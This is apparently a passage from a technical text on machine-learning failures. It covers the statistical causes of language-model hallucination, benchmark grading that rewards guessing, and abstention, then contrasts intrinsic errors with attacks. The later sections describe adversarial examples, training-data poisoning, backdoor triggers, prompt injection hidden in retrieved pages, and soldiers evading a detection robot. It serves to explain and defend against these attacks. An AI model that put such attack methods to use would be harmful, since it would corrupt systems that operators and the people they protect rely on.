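A model could avoid every error in the birthday example by writing "I don't know X's birthday" for the missing 20%. The theorem allows this, because δ would then rise to 20% and cancel the rest of the bound. But training penalizes this answer when the text states a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates then has a loss of 5.9, while one that gives 90% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 10% over the dates has a loss of 8.2. Naming a date at random therefore predicts what people write better than "I don't know" does, even though the date is nearly always false.

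The same pressure keeps δ small in general. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to the texts above the threshold and the training distribution gives them 80%. Multiplying the probability of each of those texts by 0.44, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, brings the model's share to 80% and lowers the average loss by about 0.04. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the loss changes when this rescaling begins, so training can still reduce the loss as long as δ is not zero. The argument requires that the family of models be flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and that training get close to a minimum.

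This condition is weaker than the calibration in the previous section because it compares totals at a single threshold. It also concerns how often a model writes something, not how sure it is of an answer. A chatbot that always abstains when it should would be miscalibrated by this definition, because people rarely write that way. The available evidence is consistent with this account. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards desired answers.

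Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A base model learns from such text how often people abstain on a question, but it does not learn to abstain when its own data are missing. If half the texts about a person's birthday say that it is unknown, a calibrated model abstains half the time and names a date the other half.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts that a base model never saw, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data equals the share of examples whose fact appears once. A new example from the same distribution is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it has about the same chance of concerning an unseen fact.

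Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are of birthdays that appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The unavoidable errors are on birthdays missing from the data, since a model may have memorised those that appeared once. The rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If 1,000 mentions cover 200 people once each and 40 celebrities 20 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once.

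The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question and *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday mentions, the two middle terms take off 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% when δ is zero. With a million mentions the guarantee falls to about 8%.

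The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, relies on the training data containing no information about an absent birthday, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn after training. Whatever rule the classifier uses for that person, it does no better than chance on average. The classification error is therefore at least half of the unseen share, apart from chance variation, and multiplying by the factor of 2 in the first theorem gives the full unseen share. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, which shows that the bound can't be improved much.

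This result assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that the training text has no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping the last three assumptions would generally raise error rates. The first assumption limits where the result applies. A birthday is close to arbitrary, but the right dose of a drug is usually related to the doses of similar drugs, and a model can learn that relation.

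The theory explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It is less able to explain why models so often invent references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relation between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

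### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to remove these errors, and this has substantially reduced hallucination rates. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, as it is even for a randomly guessed birthday, which is right once in 365 times.

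Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its instructions an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Scores on such tests influence which data, designs and finished models a developer keeps, so the released product also tends to guess rather than abstain.

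On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, answering 20.6% correctly compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues gives error rates of 75% and 26%, a similarly large gap.

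### The confidence threshold

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Answering with probability *p* of being right then scores, on average,

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t* and solve for the penalty:

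*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at the 75% confidence threshold as 2, which the *Nature* article corrects to 3. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average by answering if the penalty is 3, but gains 0.1 if it is 2.

A very small penalty for wrong answers would have reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini leads when the penalty is above about 0.08 per wrong answer.

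Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong acronym. Stating the penalty lets one model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, instead of applying the same level of caution to every use.

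### Testing stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They used a consistency check in which a model answers the same question twice, then returns the first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. They ran it on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. Each cell in the table shows the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

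| | Right, no rubric stated | Wrong, no rubric stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who ranks versions by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

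Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not follow the rule well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The article also reports that the technique raised accuracy by one or two points under an open rubric with no penalty. For this condition, the researchers changed the technique to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result provides little evidence about abstention. The experiment supports the claim that open-rubric scores would favour more careful models. However, no one trained a model on those scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if developers optimised for them.

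Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, so independent tests are useful. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

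As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 52% to 20% and right answers from 45% to 36%. That is an improvement wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Still, about 36% of the answers the model gave were wrong, while a model with accurate confidence that followed the rule would have been wrong on fewer than 30%. For this model, keeping the same share of answers but choosing those with the highest stated confidence was simpler and worked slightly better, with 32% wrong. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure gave erratic results, and one small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions.

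### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove that every language model hallucinates, whatever its design or training data. They represent the truth as a computable function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

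The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models at all stages of training as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to *s*₀ differs from what *h*₀ outputs, the answer to *s*₁ from what *h*₁ outputs, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question *s*ₙ instead differs from the outputs of all the models from *h*₀ through *h*ₙ, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

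The mathematics is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the title. For any model, the proof constructs a possible truth on which that model fails. It does not show that a model must fail on questions people ask. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still err extremely rarely. If each question in the list is half as common as the one before, a model that gets every question from the twenty-first onwards wrong errs about one time in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues along these lines. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), that result requires training data of sufficient quality and quantity.

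Xu and colleagues' definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines all others. It hallucinates constantly under Xu and colleagues' definition but never under their own, so much of the dispute is about how to define hallucination. The distinction matters for a mission system because an operator who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but may act on a false one.

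However, a system that abstains on every question is useless, even though it is never wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it may abstain but may never be wrong. Some statements of arithmetic follow from a standard set of axioms, some contradict the axioms, and others are left undecided. Imamura shows that no program can always finish while answering "yes" to every statement that follows from the axioms and "no" to every statement that contradicts them.

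A program that always stops and never errs has to abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted. If it answered all of them, its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no program that always stops can do this. A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time and eventually settle every statement that has either, but it would run forever on a statement that has neither.

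Imamura notes that the result is not a new theorem in computability theory and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. It also does not apply to simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only, where a program can settle every question. Data and training, not undecidability, limit how well a model can answer an intelligence analyst's question about a ship's port of registry.

### What abstention costs in practice

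*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that, in practice, a model needs a confidence score that separates true answers from false ones if it is to keep the true ones and drop the false ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this separation, as we saw with the earlier model that gives every vehicle a 50% chance of being type A.

In one simulation, a well-calibrated model had an error rate of 25%. Reducing that rate to 5% by having the model abstain when its confidence was low meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The simulated confidence score had an AUC of 0.71, which here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Published methods mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At 0.85 the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes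 negligible only at about 0.95. These figures are simulated and depend on how the confidence scores are distributed, but they explain why developers are reluctant to make models more cautious.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may fundamentally lack the ability to tell their true answers from their false ones. The evidence they cite shows that current methods do this poorly, but not that every method must. They propose that a model should express its doubt about an answer in words that match how consistently it would repeat that answer, and that "hallucination" should refer only to confident errors. A doubtful answer is often more useful than none, but the new definition doesn't reduce the number of errors, and a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would still express confidence in it.

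### What retrieval and tools change

With retrieval, software searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the model's input. A birthday cannot be predicted from a person's name, but if the input includes an obituary, the model only has to copy the date next to the name, a pattern it can learn from millions of examples. The singleton bound therefore does not limit accuracy on facts that the search finds. Similarly, a model with a calculator has to enter an arithmetic problem correctly but does not have to predict the result.

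Some errors remain even with retrieval. The search may find nothing, or a page that is wrong or out of date, and the model may misread a correct page. Suppose a search finds the right document for 90% of questions and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time. Suppose the model guesses when the document is missing, and 80% of those guesses are wrong. The total error rate is then 10.7%, with 2.7% from misreading and 8% from guessing. If the model abstained whenever the document was missing, the error rate would be 2.7%, so about three-quarters of the errors in this hypothetical case come from failing to abstain.

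Real models sometimes favour answering even when the supplied text is insufficient. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first set supplies passages that do not settle the question, the second removes a document that the answer depends on, and the third consists of questions with no definite answer. They compared each model's score for its most likely first word of an answer with its score for its most likely first word of an abstention. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the questions, with a range from 11% to 41%.

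The same scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models had computed some sign that the answer was missing. Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those they examined. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and later ones counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did by default. This improvement is evidence against the view that such errors are permanent. But an AUC of 0.81 is within the range that Yona and colleagues consider too low for models to abstain without withholding many correct answers, so the two findings are compatible.

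A model that can search must also decide when to search. Yona and colleagues argue that without a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, a model will search too often or too rarely, and will have no good basis for choosing between a retrieved page and what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues add that search can't answer some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. Accuracy will therefore stay below 100% even with perfect search, and right-or-wrong grading will still reward guessing on those questions.

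### Hallucination rates of current models

Published hallucination rates have different denominators, and the choice of denominator can change a rate severalfold. The table applies three common definitions to the SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| questions the model answered | 57% | 79% |
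| questions the model did not answer correctly | 25% | 97% |

The first figure is the most useful for estimating how many false statements a system will produce. The second indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. The third indicates how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it does not have the right answer.

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark with the most current results, uses the third definition. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its maintainer, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also publishes an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones.

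The table uses figures that Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026 for the first two models and its September figures for the third. The last three columns are calculated from the index and the published accuracy, assuming the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| | Index | Right | Wrong | Abstained or other | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
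| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest effort | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of questions, but their hallucination rates are 49% for Gemini and 73% for Claude. The rate counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Claude had fewer of these and abstained on a smaller share of them, so its rate is higher. Comparing only the hallucination rates would mislead a buyer into thinking that Claude produced far more falsehoods on this test.

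GPT-6 Astra had the highest index in September, at 44. It was outside the top three for accuracy, where third place scored 65%, so it answered at most about 21% of questions incorrectly and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 1%. It therefore declined almost every question it could not answer correctly, but the rate does not measure how many it answered correctly.

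Scores have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. The questions are hard and test recall, so models should do better on everyday questions and when they can search. But the best models of September 2026 still answered many of these questions wrongly when they could have abstained.

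One company's main index of model ability, a prominent ranking, has begun to penalize hallucination. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, a snapshot from November 2026, it gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If a model gets half of the questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstains on the rest, then answering one more question raises its expected score only if its confidence is above about 67%. If the index counted only accuracy, any confidence above zero would be enough.

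## How intrinsic failures differ from attacks

No adversary caused the failures covered so far. An attacker can cause errors that look exactly the same, such as a launcher labelled as a lorry or a false summary of a document, often by exploiting the same weaknesses. But a low error rate protects much less against an attacker than against natural causes such as bad weather, and the fixes are partly different.

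### Two taxonomies

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, lists accidents and attacks in a single catalogue. It defines a failure as intentional if an active adversary causes it in order to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm, and as unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

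They list eleven intentional failures. The table groups them by main effect and by whether the attacker violates the usual rules of access.

| Main effect | No violation of access rules | Violation of access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unwanted outputs | Altering an input; contaminating the training data (poisoning); making a physical object that misleads the model; repurposing the model for another task | Tampering with a published model; planting a hidden trigger during training (a backdoor); exploiting a bug in supporting software |
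| Stolen information | Recovering private features; finding out whether a record was in the training data; copying the model | A dishonest provider recovering a customer's training data |

Seven of the eleven attacks don't require breaking into the system. The attacker either queries the model, as any user could, or contributes data through an open channel.

Two of the six unintentional failures concern systems that learn from rewards, which may exploit a badly specified reward or damage their surroundings while pursuing a goal. The other four are distribution shift, common corruptions such as noise or tilting, unaltered inputs that happen to fool the model, and testing under unrealistic conditions. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate the last with a stop sign knocked down by the wind, which is a more realistic danger to a self-driving car than an attacker tampering with the image.

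The reasons for the division were practical. Developers and lawyers needed a shared vocabulary because they kept treating machine-learning failures as familiar attacks such as data theft. Engineers needed categories they could build into existing security work, and policymakers needed to distinguish causes before deciding which laws should apply.

The catalogue's definition of an unintentional failure requires a "formally correct" output, so it is too narrow to cover most errors in mission systems. For example, a camera that labels a type A vehicle as type B has produced an incorrect output. The catalogue also has no entry for overlapping classes or hallucination.

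The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only attacks. Its taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, explicitly leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, "such as inaccuracy". A catalogue entry, OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still described this edition in May 2026. NIST classifies an attack by several properties:

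- **Stage.** The attacker may act during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs or extract private information. For generative models, NIST adds getting around the safeguards against misuse.
- **Capability.** The attacker may control training data, labels, parameters, source code or inputs, or may only be able to send queries.
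- **Knowledge.** This ranges from full knowledge of the system to almost none.

NIST's scheme is more useful for planning a defence, because defenders using it must consider what an attacker could reach. The older catalogue is more useful at the start of an investigation, because nobody yet knows whether there was an attacker.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The formal difference is a single operation. The expected loss, E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], measures intrinsic failure as an average over cases as they occur.

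For vulnerability to altered inputs, let Δ(*x*) be the set of changes δ that an adversary can make to an input *x*. The worst-case loss is

E[max over δ in Δ(*X*) of ℓ(*f*(*X* + δ), *Y*)]

Worst-case loss, like expected loss, is an average over cases, but the adversary picks the most damaging change to each input. The adversary can normally leave an input unchanged, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the expected loss.

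Suppose an adversary can make any vehicle look up to 25 cm longer or shorter. The classifier that uses only length, with a 6.5 m cutoff, then misclassifies every type A vehicle over 6.25 m, and its error rate rises from 16% to 31%. If the adversary can change the apparent length by up to 50 cm, the error rate rises to 50%, although the error rate in an ordinary test would still be 16%.

The two measures can also rank models differently. The classifier that relies on the background has an expected error of 2%, but its worst-case error is 100% if the adversary can choose where to park. The length classifier has an error of 16% on both measures, because parking elsewhere doesn't change a vehicle's length.

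Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of inputs. In ordinary use, a model checking 10,000 vehicles a day on camera makes about ten mistakes, and nobody chooses which vehicles it gets wrong. An adversary who can find and present one of the failing inputs causes an error every time.

An adversary who can test disguises on a copy of the model may soon find one that works. If each disguise has the same 0.1% chance of working, the search takes 1,000 attempts on average and has a 99% chance of succeeding within about 4,600. If ten launchers then use the successful disguise, the camera misses all ten, yet its overall error rate for the day rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, which a supervisor could easily overlook. Cutting the model's error rate tenfold would make the search ten times longer, but the camera would still miss all ten launchers once the adversary found a disguise that worked.

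This calculation assumes that the adversary can reproduce the failing input in front of the camera. If all the model's errors came from sun glare on the lens, the adversary could not bring them about at will. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions, so the difficulty of reproducing an input does not always prevent an attack.

### Ordinary errors and adversarial examples

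An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. These examples look unlike ordinary mistakes and at first surprised researchers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that they follow from errors the model already makes on noisy images.

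They treat an image as a point with one coordinate for each of its numbers, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Random noise with a standard deviation σ in every coordinate moves the point in a random direction, by a typical distance of σ√3072. If the model is linear, all its errors lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has a standard deviation of just σ. For the noise to cause errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the boundary must therefore be

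distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and equals −2.33 for a rate of 1%.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. The typical noisy image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Noise spreads its movement over 3,072 directions, while an adversary moves only in the direction of the nearest error. Even reducing the error rate to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error to only 0.48.

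Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on several of them, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that a search could find. Most results were close to the prediction.

Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds whatever the shape of the region where the model errs. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem covers only images that are already noisy. For clean images the argument rests on measurements, and Ford and colleagues found an exception. A network trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits did resist them, but it did no better in random noise.

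### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation of what the adversary changes. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[*y* × *g*(*x*)] > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image:

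E[min over δ of *y* × *g*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Training to minimise expected loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Unlike a shortcut, a non-robust feature may remain useful on all ordinary images and fail only when someone deliberately alters it.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each training image. They altered each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked almost unchanged but had the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled as a cat. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

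| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary images. The bottom row is the stricter test because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, and the network still learned useful patterns. This account also explains why an example that fools one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

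Critics have narrowed this claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that some visible content leaks into the random version of the experiment and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and networks trained on them learned nothing that carried over to ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features are one of several causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explicitly separates these causes and calls blind spots specific to one set of trained weights "adversarial bugs".

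Researchers also disagree about the nature of the features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, arguing that a truly useful set of features should be enough on its own for learning good representations of images.

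Kindermans and Staats (2022) raise a harder objection to the idea of a common root in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They built an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between classes, where they could approximate training on unlimited data. The remaining test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. But when the researchers allowed only altered images that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary test errors. Training with random noise had a similar effect.

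Most of the adversarial errors in that experiment were thus out-of-distribution failures. More data from the same distribution would not remove them, because such data contains no examples where the adversary operates. The errors are intrinsic only in the weak sense, since different training reduced them. The result comes from one artificial task, but it fits the other evidence. A model can have nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary test data and still be easy to attack.

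Poisoning and backdoors need a different explanation because the attacker changes the training data, and the training algorithm may fit the altered data perfectly well. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a traffic-sign classifier that researchers trained to read stop signs as speed limits when the signs carried a particular sticker. The classifier would pass an ordinary accuracy test on signs without the sticker.

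### Accidents and attacks compared

| | Intrinsic failure | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the input | Nobody selects it to cause an error | An adversary looks for an input that fails |
| Repeatability | Recurs when similar conditions do, at a rate that testers can estimate | Recurs whenever the adversary chooses, until the defender changes something |
| Evidence left behind | Errors that follow the weather, site or software version | Possibly altered objects, unusual queries or changed files, but sometimes nothing |
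| What a test proves | A random sample puts a limit on the error rate in similar conditions | A successful attack proves a weakness, while a failed attack rules out little beyond that attempt |
| Remedy | Representative data, abstention, limits on where the system operates | Training on altered inputs, control of access, checks on the origin of data and models |

The row on tests explains why claims of security against attack have not held up. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an attack that their designers did not foresee. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences before publishing them. Of the hundreds of defences published between 2014 and 2019, Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose results a third party had confirmed. They also found that several defences that later proved useless had not improved performance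 on random noise either, so a simple test for accidental failures could have exposed them.

Remedies for attacks and intrinsic failures overlap, but they can also conflict. The one confirmed defence against attacks was adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss by training on altered images. It made a CIFAR-10 network better at handling blur and noise. But under the most severe reduction in contrast, the network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network, and it also did worse in simulated fog. An army that used adversarial training to protect its vehicles' cameras from tampering, without testing them in fog, might lose more vehicles overall.

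### Attributing an incident

Suppose a camera has missed a launcher and a commander wants to know whether the enemy arranged it. An investigator could proceed as follows.

1. **Rerun the saved input on the saved version of the model.** If the answer is now correct, the fault lay elsewhere, for example in changed software or a faulty data link.
2. **Compare the model and its training data with trusted copies.** Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a public collection in which one model's digital fingerprint did not match the published one, and 22 models had no fingerprint at all. A mismatch suggests tampering, though a careless update would also cause one.
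3. **Recreate the scene without any suspicious element.** If the error disappears when a sticker comes off and returns when it goes back on, the sticker caused it. Someone still has to find out who put it there and why.
4. **Check the test record for the same conditions.** If the model often misses vehicles in snow, a miss in snow needs no adversary to explain it.
5. **Look for preparation.** Long runs of nearly identical queries are suspicious. With language models, the investigator should read the retrieved documents, because an outsider can hide instructions in a web page or email. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used such instructions to produce false summaries, which a reader could easily mistake for hallucinations.

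A miss is stronger evidence of an attack when tests show that the model is normally reliable in the same conditions. Suppose 2% of launchers carry a disguise that always works, and the camera misses 5% of the rest by accident. Then 29% of the missed launchers are disguised. In snow, where the camera misses half of the undisguised launchers, only 4% of the missed launchers are disguised.

If the camera misses the same launcher three times, and accidental misses are independent, the probability of a disguise rises to 99%. Three misses on the same foggy morning are not independent, because the fog could have caused all of them. The investigator needs misses under different conditions before relying on that figure.

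An error caused by an invisible change doesn't prove that someone attacked the system. Ford and colleagues tested a network on noisy photographs, and it was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves but 10% accurate on the published copies. The only cause of the drop was file compression, which had altered the copies in ways that are hard to see. In one case the network labelled a space shuttle as a submarine, with no adversary involved. A clean access log doesn't rule out an attack, since most of the attacks in Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue break no access rule.

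An adversary may present an input that also occurs naturally, and then nothing in the image shows whether the failure was intrinsic or an attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also cite theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection could find, although nobody has established that these are practical. Both results concern what someone can learn from the input or the model alone, but an investigator may also have witnesses, captured equipment or a recovered sticker.

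Training data raise the same difficulty. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added malicious records, at a rate of 8%, to data for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. A clerk who entered weights in the wrong unit could also corrupt the doses, because the model would learn from those records in the same way. Without a record of where each entry came from, a hospital might never find out whether the cause was an attack or a mistake.

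When it is unclear whether a failure was an accident or an attack, the operator should repair the weakness and plan for the failure to happen again. These precautions take some extra effort if the failure was an accident, but they matter more if it was an attack, because the adversary already knows that the attack works.

### The Marines, camouflage and decoys

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test that belongs to both categories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day they tried to touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid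 under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

This was an attack because the Marines were trying to make the model fail. It worked through distribution shift, since the training data showed people walking and the Marines moved in other ways during the test. They did not need to know how the model worked or calculate how to alter its input. If a child playing a game had crawled past under the same box, the system might have missed the child too, and that would have been an intrinsic failure.

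The test is weak evidence about detection systems in general. Task & Purpose gives no detection rate for Marines who walked normally, so the size of the drop is unknown. Scharre himself said the result did not represent what such systems could do in 2023. The test is better evidence about how quickly people adapt. DARPA could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the Marines had found several ways to avoid detection in a day and could have looked for others.

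Camouflage is harder to classify. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it exists in nature and that armies have practised it for hundreds of years or more. A crew that paints its vehicle green to hide it from human eyes may also hide it from a model the crew has never heard of. Such a miss falls between an intrinsic failure and an attack, because an adversary is involved but did not try to defeat the model.

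The developers need to know whether the enemy will respond to the model. If the paint stays the same, the developers can photograph painted vehicles, retrain the model and measure an error rate that will hold for a while. If the enemy repaints after every update, last month's error rate predicts little, and the worst-case loss is a better guide.

An adversary can use decoys to create errors that no learner could avoid. Suppose an army fields ten launchers and thirty inflatable copies that look identical to the camera. A detector that flags all forty is right 25% of the time, and no amount of training will help it pick out the real ones. This is the problem of overlapping classes again, except that the adversary produced the overlap and can increase it by inflating more copies.

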